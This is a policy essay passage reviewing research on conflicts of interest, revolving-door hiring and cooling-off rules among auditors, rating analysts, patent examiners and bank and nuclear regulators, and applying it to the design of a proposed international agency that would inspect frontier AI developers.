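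### Biased judgement without a bribe

The Gujarat auditors who invented readings must have known they were doing so. Accountants judging whether a company's books are fair often have no clear answer to find, and they may not notice their own bias. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often without their noticing.

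Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, first tested the idea on 139 auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms. Each read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for the others. This difference was modest but statistically significant, while the difference in how favourably the two groups valued the disputed items fell just short of significance. The clients were fictional and no money changed hands. The auditors also had reason to be careful, since they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

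In a second experiment, 112 people, mostly young adults recruited around two universities, played buyers, sellers and their agents in the sale of a company. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value. They earned a $3 bonus if it came within $3 million of a panel of professors' valuation, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents privately put the value at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew their role had affected them, but they thought it had shifted their estimates by less than $1 million. How the experimenters paid them for their advice (a flat fee, a share of the client's gain or the hope of future business) made no significant difference to the private estimates.

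A third experiment paid every agent a flat $9 and varied how well agents knew their clients. The gap between the two sides persisted. Agents who never met their client seemed less biased, but the difference could have been due to chance. Fifty-seven percent of the agents bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, and only 25% were right.

These results seem to conflict with those from Gujarat, where better incentives made the same firms more honest. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. A pollution auditor who wants to be accurate can record the instrument's reading, but an agent valuing a company has to form an opinion, and wanting a bonus does not improve that opinion. The bonus was also only $3, so a larger one might have made people think harder. Moore and colleagues infer that heavier criminal penalties will do little against bias that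 people cannot see in themselves.

The hypothetical inspector who weighs a job offer against the risk of exposure therefore represents only one kind of risk. Another inspector might be lenient while sincerely believing she is fair, and a bonus or a threat would not correct that. A back-check still could, because it replaces her reading with another person's as well as deterring dishonesty. For matters of opinion, the agency could ask a second reviewer who had never dealt with the company to decide without seeing the first reviewer's conclusion.

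The first experiment gives some support to the draft treaties' arrangement, in which inspectors work for the agency or for governments and never for the company. Auditors who imagined working for an investor were stricter. But in the other two experiments, agents' private estimates were biased after they had finished acting for a client, so specialists who spent years defending a developer's methods might be biased when they join the agency to judge them. Auditors embedded in a company for months might also begin to see its problems from its side, even if someone else pays them.

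### Declaring an interest

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse, so making inspectors declare their shares and past employers may not be a simple remedy. According to Relias Media's *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, they divided 146 students into advisors and estimators and asked them to value six jars of coins, each containing between $10.01 and $27.06. The advisors could pick up the jars and take their time studying them. They then advised the estimators, who earned money for accurate guesses. Some advisors earned more when the estimators guessed high.

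Estimators did not discount the advice of these conflicted advisors as much as they should have, even when they knew about the conflict. The advisors exaggerated more when the conflict was disclosed. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisors inflate their advice because they expect listeners to discount it, and that a warning makes them feel entitled to mislead. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in further experiments on why disclosure backfires.

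Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that feedback, sanctions and professional norms may reduce the harm, but object that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the advisor is lying. Cain is defending his own earlier result, but the objection is reasonable when advisors believe their own biased advice.

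Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed as well. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) summarises studies of American laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of several classes of drugs, both branded and generic. A federal law had little effect on average payments and led companies to pay more to fewer doctors. Another study found that in states that published the payments, doctors who had accepted less than $100 received less, while those who had accepted more received more. Publicity may deter people with a small financial interest but not those with a large one.

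Disclosure would serve an AI agency best when someone other than the recipient of the advice acts on the declaration. A director who reads that an inspector owns shares in a developer can send a different one, so no one has to guess how far to discount the first inspector's opinion. If the agency merely attached the declaration to her report, Council members, who probably know less about training runs than the students did about coins, would have to guess as the students with the jars did.

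### Bond ratings paid for by borrowers

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors paid for Standard & Poor's (S&P) ratings until July 1974, when S&P began charging the borrowers, known as issuers. Moody's had made the same change four years earlier, so Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, could compare S&P's ratings before and after the change, using Moody's ratings of the same bonds as the benchmark.

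When only Moody's charged bond issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the two no longer differed. Jiang and colleagues, in a summary of the work, put the average rise at about a fifth of a rating category. This rise lowered issuers' interest rates by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving the issuer $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade.

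Another possible explanation is that issuers who pay also provide better information. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies that charged issuers became better and quicker at predicting default than those that charged investors. Both findings could be true, but better information alone would not obviously raise ratings only where fees or stakes were high, unless those issuers also had the most favorable information to share. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) recounts that S&P and Moody's settled with the US government over inflated ratings they gave mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis, and that critics still doubt that fear for their reputation keeps agencies honest.

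Charging investors can also bias ratings. In an experiment described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants' ratings leaned towards the investment positions of the clients they worked for, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors to scrutinise the result. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, a theoretical paper, argues that regulators' reliance on ratings probably distorted them more than who paid for them did.

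Neither draft treaty lets AI companies pay the agency, so the direct conflict of interest at S&P would not arise unless the agency accepted safety certificates from private evaluators that developers paid. Regulators' reliance on those certificates would add to the problem, because a company that needs one to qualify for a carve-out has reason to prefer a lenient evaluator, while a company that wants information about its model has some reason to prefer a competent one. Government money would bring a bias like that of investors, because a state with large investments in AI might favour generous findings about its own companies. The paired American and Chinese inspections in the later draft would at least set two such biases against each other.

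### Research paid for by manufacturers

An agency that takes no money from companies could still rely on research they paid for. Medicine has the most extensive evidence on how such funding affects research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that synthesises medical evidence, pooled 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by funder. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

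Lundh and colleagues found that studies with industry sponsors were 27% more likely than other studies to report that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach conclusions in its favour. They rate the evidence for the first figure as moderate in quality and for the second as low. They had only four papers on harmful side effects, too few to tell whether sponsorship made a difference. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched the studies' own results less often. Yet sponsored studies looked no worse on the standard checks of method, and they did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who receives the treatment.

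A sponsor can shape a result in ways that such checks do not cover. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) reports that the reviewers' list of these ways includes how a sponsor frames the question, designs the trial, analyses the data and chooses which findings to publish. Even a flawlessly run trial can mislead if it compares a new drug with a weak rival.

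One weakness of the comparison is that sponsors are not assigned to trials at random. Companies may mainly fund trials of drugs they already expect to work, which would produce favourable results without any bias. The same problem affects more recent data. Among 409 industry-sponsored trials in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 92% of those funded by industry alone favoured the sponsor's product, against about 80% of those with mixed funding. The choice of drugs does not as easily explain the mismatch between results and conclusions, because both come from the same study.

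The nearest equivalent at an AI agency would be a developer's evidence that a new training technique belongs on the approved list. Reviewers could check every step of the developer's tests, find no error and still be misled, because the developer had chosen which dangers to test for and which models to compare. The agency would be safer if it set the questions itself and made companies register their tests before running them and hand over all the results. Its own tests of finished models would come too late for the first decision, because officials must approve a technique before anyone uses it in a large training run. At that point, the developer may have run the only experiments.

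## Statistical studies of regulators who move to industry

Economists have matched officials' decisions with the jobs they took later to test whether the prospect of a job in industry makes officials lenient (the quid pro quo hypothesis) or diligent (the schooling hypothesis). The results conflict. Zheng, in *The revolving door*, describes a growing literature that finds either no conclusive sign of capture or that officials who later move to industry act more aggressively towards it. But when researchers compared how the same kind of official treated a future employer and everyone else, they found that officials favoured their future employers.

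### Patent examiners

Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether an invention deserves a patent and how much the patent covers. Many leave within a few years for the law firms that file applications for inventors. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked about a million applications from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who decided them, and used the office's lists of licensed practitioners to find which firms later hired those examiners. The office assigns applications within each specialist unit more or less at random, so examiners could not pick easy ones from firms they liked.

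Tabakovic and Wollmann's strictest test compares each examiner's decisions on the future employer's applications with the same examiner's decisions on all other applications, adjusting for each firm's usual success rate. A generous examiner or an excellent law firm therefore could not produce a difference on its own. Examiners still granted 12.6% more patents (8.5 percentage points) to the firms that later hired them. Looser comparisons gave estimates as high as 17.6%.

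Admiration for a firm's work could also lead an examiner both to approve its applications and to join it later, but several further results make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Examiners also favoured other potential employers in the same postal district as the firm they joined, by about five percentage points. They favoured the firm they joined by an average of 7.4 points in years of weak private job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth. Examiners who left tended to end up working near their old universities and were more generous to firms in those areas, while examiners who stayed at the office had no such preference.

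Examiners also granted broader patents to the firms that later hired them. An examiner normally makes applicants narrow their broadest claim, which adds about 65 words to it, but examiners' future employers added 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words. Later patents cited the patents that examiners granted to their future employers 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker inventions.

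Tabakovic and Wollmann think a tacit understanding is more likely than an explicit deal, since an examiner who is about to ask a firm for a job may avoid annoying it. They cannot distinguish the two with their data, or determine whether the patent office would do better if examiners had no prospect of industry jobs. Patents granted by examiners who later left received 6% to 9% more citations than those granted by their colleagues, so these examiners may have judged better than average except where a possible employer was involved. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore do not recommend limits on where examiners may work next, since these might drive away talented people.

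### Credit analysts

Analysts at rating agencies sometimes leave for companies whose bonds they have rated. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared the departing analysts' ratings with those of other agencies. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before switching jobs, but the study found no evidence that they inflated other firms' ratings. Market measures of the employers' credit quality also indicated that the inflated ratings had become less informative.

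The effect was modest, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation in the ratings according to Tabakovic and Wollmann. The true effect might be larger, because the benchmark agencies also charged the companies they rated, and the comparison would not detect a bias that all agencies shared. Analysts also choose where to apply, so some may have joined a company because they already thought unusually well of it.

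Investment banks arrange and sell bonds backed by pools of loans, and they also hire analysts who rate such bonds. Barney Frank, one of the architects of the Dodd-Frank banking reforms, thought the idea that an analyst would criticise a bank and then hope for a job there "goes against what we know about human nature" (quoted in Kempf 2019, *The Job Rating Game*). Kempf tested this view by linking analysts' careers to their ratings of these bonds, and judged accuracy by whether the initial ratings later needed correction.

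Banks more often hired the accurate analysts. Kempf then used two separate sources of variation in an analyst's chance of joining a bank, and found that accuracy improved as the chance rose. This is some of the best evidence for the schooling hypothesis, because it does not rest only on comparing people who left with people who stayed. Yet according to Tabakovic and Wollmann, an earlier version of her paper also found that analysts favoured future employers, by about as much as in the study by Cornaggia and colleagues. Analysts who rate most bonds accurately can evidently still be generous on a few.

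Ratings are also public, and an analyst who rated a bond highly is embarrassed if it defaults. Tabakovic and Wollmann doubt that results from rating agencies apply easily to government employees, whose work no market checks. The same doubt would apply to AI inspectors, since most of what they wrote would be secret.

### Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices financial markets, and many of its lawyers go on to defend companies against it. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traces the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases of false accounting from 1990 to 2007. By the end of the period, 31% had left for private law firms and 58% were still at the SEC. Because 93% of the cases ended in settlement, winning was a poor measure of the lawyers' effort.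 deHaan and colleagues judged effort by how much money the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case and whether the SEC charged the chief executive, who could be an influential enemy for a lawyer looking for work.

Lawyers who left for law firms of any kind differed little from the rest, except that they obtained more money in the cases that produced any. Those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC were clearly tougher. An increase in a firm's experience of such work from the middle of the range to the 75th percentile was associated with 28% more money, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive.

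Some lawyers bound for the specialist firms were exceptions. Those based in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, had weaker results on some measures, as did those whose new firms already employed many former SEC lawyers. Contacts may matter more than skill in both settings. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business reports that the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted 789 notices over five years in which former SEC staff declared that they would represent outside companies before the agency. Some filed the notice within days of leaving.

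The main weakness is that the sample includes only civil cases the SEC filed. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could do more by not filing a case at all, and the SEC does not release data on people it investigated but took no action against. deHaan and colleagues tried to address this by examining heavily publicised cases, which the SEC could hardly drop, so any favours would have to take the form of lighter charges. They found no difference in these cases. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the watchdog group, told The New York Times that his colleagues had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before an investigation reached litigation.

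### Bank supervisors and the firms that hire them

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 34,000 CVs of people who had worked for an American banking regulator from a professional networking website. They compared movements between regulators and private firms with the number of severe orders, such as orders to stop a dangerous practice, that regulators issued in each state and year. More people left for industry when enforcement was harsh, the opposite of what the researchers reasoned would happen if leniency helped regulators get industry jobs. The number joining the regulators also rose at those times, by roughly six times as much as the number leaving.

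Lucca and colleagues think this fits the schooling hypothesis, since people may join a regulator to learn new rules and then sell the knowledge. But they call their own evidence "admittedly naïve". Their data don't link individuals to the decisions they made, so the people who left in strict years could have been the most lenient in the office. Local bank failures might also produce more orders and lead the surviving banks to hire people who understood them. Lucca and colleagues cite an older study that did link careers with decisions, in which Cohen (1986) found that members of the US Federal Communications Commission who later worked in the industry voted more often in its favour during their final year.

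Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, followed executives at American financial firms from 2001 to 2015. When a firm announced that it had hired a former regulator, its share price rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry. Investors might have expected the hire to bring favours from the regulator's former agency or better risk management.

Firms appeared to be better managed after the hire. In the next quarter, their firm-specific share price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average, and they had less debt relative to their size. Shive and Forster saw no such change when firms hired executives without regulatory experience, or from an agency that did not regulate them. They also found little evidence that firms faced fewer enforcement actions or lower fines in the two years before and after a hire.

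However, Shive and Forster could count only public enforcement. Lucca and colleagues explain that regulators typically deal with banks in good standing through private letters and memoranda. A regulator could easily do a bank a favour by sending another private letter instead of issuing a public order. Shive and Forster conclude only that any exchange of favours is not flagrant. Their measures of risk also describe the firm after the hire, so they are better evidence of what the firm wanted than of how the regulator had behaved in office.

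Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang followed senior federal regulators and found that those who moved between government and industry oversaw more rules, and more complex ones, and issued more enforcement actions. The amount of regulation is a weak test of capture, though a summary of their work treats the finding as a challenge to the idea. Firms may want rules that restrict their competitors, as the railways in Stigler's account wanted strict limits on trucks. Lucca and colleagues also warn that officials have a reason to make rules needlessly complicated if knowledge of complicated rules raises their later salaries.

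### Former employers and rotating inspectors

Officials also bring loyalties from their former employers. Texas McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* describes research by Kubic, Silva and Toynbee (2026) on SEC accountants who review companies' financial statements. A reviewer who once worked for the accounting firm Deloitte, for example, is less likely to detect an error in statements that Deloitte audited, even with no financial stake in the company and no continuing relationship with the auditor. The bias fades over several years at the SEC, but restrictions on officials who move between industry and government usually last one or two years and mainly cover direct ties.

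deHaan and colleagues had found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who came from private law firms and the others. That sample was small, with 195 pairings of a lawyer and a case, and every case in it had already led to charges. A reviewer's old loyalties may matter more at the earlier stage, when she decides whether a figure looks odd enough to question. Even the newer result probably understates the problem, because researchers can count a missed error only if someone else eventually finds it.

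If inspectors become lenient when they grow close to a company, an agency could rotate them. American banking provides evidence on rotation, because state and federal supervisors take turns examining many of the same banks. The schedule is fixed in advance, according to a seminar summary from the Hoover Institution, so neither supervisor can time its examinations to a bank's condition. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used this rotation to compare the ratings that state and federal supervisors gave the same bank. Federal supervisors were tougher and lowered ratings almost twice as often. Banks also failed more often where state supervisors were more lenient, which suggests that the federal ratings were more accurate.

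Job prospects do not seem to explain the gap. Lucca and colleagues point out that state supervisors who gave harsher ratings were more likely to leave for the private sector. Agarwal and his co-authors linked the gap to state supervisors' concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to their smaller resources. A state supervisor can be close to a bank because both depend on the same local economy.

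These results support rotation between bodies with different loyalties, a stronger measure than rotating staff within one agency. The joint American and Chinese inspections that Scher and colleagues propose would go further by bringing both bodies to the same site at once. An agency like the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's draft would have to rely on rotating its own staff, who might all share the same outlook. The patent office also shows that random assignment stops an examiner from choosing a favoured firm's file, but not from being generous when she is assigned it.

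Sympathy for an industry does not always make an inspector lenient. Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite (1992) surveyed Australian nursing-home inspectors and found that identifying with the industry, sympathising with particular homes' difficulties in meeting the standards, and lacking toughness were separate attitudes, though people often lump them together as capture. The survey gave only limited support to the idea that careers in the industry produce these attitudes. A questionnaire cannot show how inspectors would act if the industry might offer them a much better job, which nursing homes seldom do.

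### Why the results conflict

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that whether the revolving door looks desirable depends on the agency. The patent office and the SEC do different work, but much of the conflict between findings also comes from what researchers measured. Tabakovic and Wollmann, like Cornaggia and colleagues, compared an official's treatment of a future employer with the treatment of others. deHaan and colleagues mostly measured how tough a lawyer's cases were in general, and Lucca and colleagues counted a whole agency's orders.

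An official can be strict in general and lenient toward one firm. Suppose an inspector is five percentage points stricter than her colleagues on 95 files and 20 points more lenient on the five files from the company she hopes to join. Averaged over all 100 files, she is 3.75 points stricter, so her record would support the schooling hypothesis in a study of averages. Society might accept that trade-off for pollution or accounting fraud. But an agency meant to prevent a single catastrophic training run could fail despite her strict overall record if the dangerous run was in one of those five files.

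The future employer's business matters too. The SEC lawyers and the patent examiners both moved from government to law firms, but those firms benefit from different conduct. A patent firm earns its fees by getting applications approved, so an examiner's leniency helps it directly. A firm that defends companies against the SEC gets business because companies fear the agency, and a lawyer who wins large penalties demonstrates a skill the firm can sell. Leniency to one defendant might please that defendant's lawyers, but it would do nothing for the other firms that might hire the SEC lawyer. Investment banks may similarly have wanted analysts who understood how to rate complicated bonds, whatever ratings they had given in the past.

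Regulators who leave for industry may be more able than those who stay, and might get tougher results without any thought of a future job. Lucca and colleagues found that the best-educated bank regulators stayed about two years less than others, where the median stay was six years. SEC lawyers who left for law firms were more likely to have attended an elite law school. deHaan and colleagues allowed for schooling and experience. They argue that ability alone would have made all departing lawyers look tougher, but only those who joined specialist firms did. This weakens the ability explanation, though specialist firms might also be the best at spotting ability.

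Selection can also hide leniency. An official who went easy on a company but never got the job, or who changed her mind about moving, would appear in the data as someone who stayed. Such cases would make the leniency of those who left look less unusual than it was. Tabakovic and Wollmann reduced this problem by including firms near the eventual employer, but they had to guess from geography which other firms an examiner had in mind.

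The studies give stronger evidence of leniency towards particular employers than of a general softening by officials who plan to leave. There is real evidence for schooling, but it mostly concerns overall effort and skill. An official can work harder overall and still favour a prospective employer, so this evidence doesn't rule out the quid pro quo hypothesis.

### Conditions an AI agency would share

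An AI inspector would be more like a patent examiner than an SEC lawyer, because the company seeking her approval might also want to hire her. That company would benefit directly if she allowed a training run or added a technique to the approved list. But if the treaty created a market for compliance consultants, they might want to hire her too, and they would value an inspector known for finding what others missed, much as the specialist firms valued tough SEC lawyers.

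The pay gap would be far larger for AI inspectors than for patent examiners. After two years, a patent examiner typically earns $75,000 to $104,000 a year including incentive pay, while patent agents can expect $100,000 or more and patent attorneys can start at up to $160,000. Tabakovic and Wollmann measured favours by examiners who could at most roughly double their pay by leaving, whereas a frontier developer could offer many times an inspector's salary. Nobody has measured how leniency grows with the size of the reward, so the patent figures cannot be scaled up in proportion, but they do show that the reward need not be enormous.

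An inspector who specialises in frontier training would have only a handful of possible employers, and she would inspect all of them, whereas a patent examiner can look for work at the hundreds of American law firms that file patents. Brezis and Cariolle studied the 20 biggest diversified US banks and found that the top five were more likely to hire the regulators with the most "bureaucratic capital", meaning the knowledge and connections that officials accumulate in office. If AI followed that pattern, the companies with the most to gain from a favour would also be the most likely to hire the best-connected inspectors.

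Favours would also be harder to detect if inspectors had only a few potential employers. Tabakovic and Wollmann could detect an examiner's generosity to one firm because the same examiner treated other firms normally. An inspector who might work for any of five developers has a reason to be mildly lenient to all five, so comparing her treatment of them would not reveal the leniency. Researchers would have to compare it with her treatment of companies she did not want to join, or with the decisions of an inspector who had different job prospects.

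Patent examiners also decide largely alone. A supervisor must review a junior examiner's decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this review as mostly a formality, because supervisors are busy and rejecting a decision slows their unit down. Yudkowsky and Soares's draft counts 30 days of silence as approval, which would put reviewers under similar pressure. Requiring two signatures on each run, as Scher and colleagues propose, would help if each signatory had read the code.

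In the patent data, examiners' favours to possible future employers were less than half as large in years of weak job growth as in years of strong growth. This gives a rough idea of how far a fall in hiring during a halt would reduce the temptation to favour developers. The favours did not disappear in weak years, perhaps because examiners were thinking of jobs a few years away.

The agency could hardly rely on statistics to catch such favours among its own staff. Suppose it approved 63% of applications, as the patent office did, and its inspectors favoured future employers by the same 8.5 percentage points. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it would need about 475 decisions on companies that later hired the inspector and 475 comparable decisions on others. An agency with a few hundred inspectors, few of whom had yet left, might take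 years to collect that many, and companies would have finished the runs by then. A second inspection, by contrast, can expose a false report within weeks.

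## Cooling-off periods in banking, securities and nuclear regulation

Agencies can seldom prove that an official has favoured a future employer, so they try to prevent this by restricting what staff may own, how long they may inspect one site and where they may work next. Cooling-off rules vary most in what they forbid. Some let a departing official take any job at once and restrict only her contact with former colleagues. Others forbid the job itself for a time, and Japan permanently bars its nuclear regulators from transferring to some parts of the government.

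### Limits on contact

The main American rule on cooling-off periods is section 207 of the federal criminal code (18 U.S.C. § 207). It covers the whole executive branch, including independent agencies such as the SEC, and is stricter for more senior officials.

| Former official | Period | Contact forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who took a personal and substantial part in a matter involving specific parties | Permanent | With any federal agency or court, about that matter |
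| Anyone with official responsibility for such a matter in their last year | Two years | With any federal agency or court, about that matter |
| Senior staff, mostly defined by pay | One year | With the former agency, about any matter |
| The Vice President and the highest-paid officials | Two years | With the former agency and top officials across the executive branch, about any matter |

In each case the offence is to contact officials on someone else's behalf to influence them. A violation can bring a fine and up to a year in prison, or up to five years if it is wilful, according to *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023). A court can add a civil penalty of $50,000 or the amount the person earned from the violation, whichever is greater.

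None of these bans stops anyone from taking a job. Kalmenovitz and his co-authors describe how the one-year ban applies to a senior SEC lawyer who joins a firm that defends clients against the SEC. She may not write to SEC staff or meet with them, even about a case that began after she left. But she may advise the firm's clients behind the scenes, help colleagues prepare for those meetings, and discuss SEC business with members of Congress. An AI inspector under the same rule could join a developer the day after she resigned and explain how her former colleagues chose which sites to visit. The secrecy duties in the draft treaties might forbid her to reveal some of this, but the agency would struggle to find out what she told her new employer in private.

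The bans on specific matters also do not cover general rules. An official who had helped set a training threshold could lobby her former colleagues about it as soon as she left, unless she was senior, because that work would not have involved a specific company. The threshold and the list of approved techniques would matter more to most developers than a decision on any single run.

Two lesser-known clauses would be relevant to an AI agreement. For a year after leaving government, officials who helped to negotiate a treaty during their last year in office, and who had confidential information about it, may not use that information to advise others on the continuing negotiation. The statute counts only agreements that need the Senate's consent as treaties, so the clause would not cover an AI agreement concluded in another form. The one-year ban also covers private-company employees temporarily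 posted to an agency under the government's exchange programme, whatever their pay.

### A ban on joining the bank

Congress went further for bank examiners after a scandal at Riggs Bank in Washington. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had found serious weaknesses in the bank's controls against money laundering since 1997. *Money Laundering and Foreign Corruption* (2004), a staff report of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that the OCC's lead examiner at Riggs advised his superiors in 2001 against formal action because the bank had promised to improve. It also reported that in July 2002 he told examiners to keep a memorandum about accounts held by Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile, out of the OCC's electronic files. He accepted a job at Riggs about a month later. He testified that he did not recall giving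 the order, according to American Banker's *In Brief*.

The Senate investigators thought he had become "more of an advocate for the bank than an arms-length regulator". They also found that after joining the bank he had attended meetings with OCC staff about its weaknesses. OCC rules forbade this for two years without the approval of its ethics office, which he had not sought. But the job offer cannot explain everything that went wrong. Senior OCC staff accepted his advice in 2001, and they took no action in 2002 when they learned that the bank had hidden the Pinochet accounts for two years. The bank was not fined until 2004.

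The investigators recommended a one-year wait before a lead examiner could join a bank he had overseen. *Job Provision Born of Riggs Scandal* (Day, 2004) reported that Congress had put such a wait into an intelligence bill that December. The ban (12 U.S.C. 1820(k)) took effect a year later. For one year after leaving, a senior examiner may not accept pay as an employee, officer, director or consultant from a bank she examined or from a company that controls it. If she does, regulators must seek an order removing her from the job and barring her from the banking industry for up to five years, a fine of up to $250,000, or both.

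The ban applies to few people. The Federal Register's *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005) defines a senior examiner as someone with continuing, broad and lead responsibility for examining a particular bank. The work must be a substantial part of her job and involve routine contact with the bank's staff, and she must have done it for at least two of her last twelve months. An examiner who led only a review of a bank's credit risk or computer systems is not covered, nor is one who divides her time among many banks. The regulators thought such examiners were unlikely to form the close relationship that worried Congress.

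That reasoning would be weaker at an AI agency, where a specialist in training methods might divide her time among only five or six developers and know the engineers at all of them. Under the bank rule, she could take a job at any of those developers immediately.

The ban also has gaps for the examiners it covers. A senior examiner of one bank may join a sister company owned by the same parent, and may join a consulting firm that works for the bank if she stays out of that work. The head of the agency can waive the ban if this would not harm the integrity of its supervision, though the regulators expected to do so only in special circumstances. The rule also does not prevent a bank from making up for the wait with higher pay afterwards. The period was still one year in June 2026, according to *One-year post-employment restriction* in the eCFR, a continuously updated online version of the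 federal rules.

If the ban had existed in 2002, the Riggs examiner would have had to wait until 2003, when the bank might have had less use for him. The ban would not have prevented the lenient advice of 2001 unless he had already been thinking of a job there and the delay had made the job less attractive. A different criminal provision, section 208, forbids an official, before he leaves, to take part in matters affecting a company with which he is negotiating for a job, but this rule depends on somebody knowing about the negotiation.

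### Approval case by case in Europe

European Union institutions rely more on reviewing each move individually. Under Article 16 of the EU's Staff Regulations, former officials must report any new job they take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to work they did in their last three years of service and could conflict with the institution's interests, the institution may forbid it or attach conditions. Senior officials normally may not lobby their former institution's staff for a year after leaving.

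The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has a similar duty. The 2013 regulation that gave it this role requires it to assess in advance the jobs that supervisors plan to take within two years of leaving, and to set cooling-off periods in proportion to the conflict of interest. The ECB's staff rules set longer waits for more senior people and for those who directly supervised the bank they want to join. These rules cover more supervisors than the American examiner ban.

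Case-by-case review of staff moves works only if the institution is willing to refuse them. In 2019 Adam Farkas, executive director of the European Banking Authority (EBA), resigned to head the Association for Financial Markets in Europe, which lobbies for banks. The EBA coordinates stress tests of the EU's leading banks, for which the banks give it commercially sensitive information. The EBA approved the move with extensive restrictions. Banks (2020) reports in *EBA risked perpetuating one of the core regulatory problems* that the European Parliament condemned the move in January 2020.

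The European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found that the EBA should have forbidden the job and should have protected its confidential information as soon as it learned of Farkas's plans (*Ombudsman inquiry finds the EBA should have forbidden Executive Director's move*, 2020). According to *Ombudsman*, a summary by the EU staff union USF, she considered that if this move did not justify using the power to forbid a job, no move would. Neither finding was that Farkas had favoured banks while in office.

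Probably no restrictions would have been enough, because the head of a lobby group directs its work even if he never writes to his old authority, and its members benefit from his knowledge of how the authority makes decisions. The people who would have to refuse such a request are also the applicant's colleagues, and some may hope for a similar job one day.

The Ombudsman's recommendations are not binding, and these came after Farkas had resigned, but they did change the EBA's policy for later cases. The Parliament Magazine's *European Ombudsman urges EU institutions to take tougher stance* (2020) reported in September that the EBA was ready to forbid senior staff to take certain posts, and Reuters later reported that the EBA had carried out the recommendations. If a fixed ban had applied in 2019, the EBA would not have had to decide whether to allow Farkas's move.

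### Nuclear inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, focuses more on conflicts of interest while staff are in office. Its ethics regulation bars staff in many posts, and their spouses and minor children, from owning shares in companies on an NRC list that includes reactor operators and manufacturers. Resident inspectors, who work full time at the plants they inspect, may stay at one site for at most seven years. Some treaty bodies similarly limit how long their inspectors may serve.

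Inspectors who leave the NRC come under the same contact bans as other federal officials, which the NRC's *Key Elements for 18 U.S.C. § 207(a)(1) and (a)(2)* (2021) sets out. Section 207 would not stop an inspector from going straight to work for the owner of the plant she had inspected. The limit on postings does at least help keep her from growing too close to the plant's staff while she is posted there.

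Japan adopted an unusually strict rule on staff transfers after the Fukushima accident of 2011, when official inquiries found that power companies had captured their regulators. It set up a Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012. Many officials in the authority's secretariat came from ministries that promoted nuclear power and would normally have expected to return to them. The law that created the authority therefore forbids all secretariat officials, including junior staff, to transfer to government bodies that promote nuclear energy. For its first five years, this "no-return rule", as officials call it, allowed exceptions where there was a compelling reason, taking account of the person's wishes and abilities. The rule binds the government as an employer and carries no fine or prison term.

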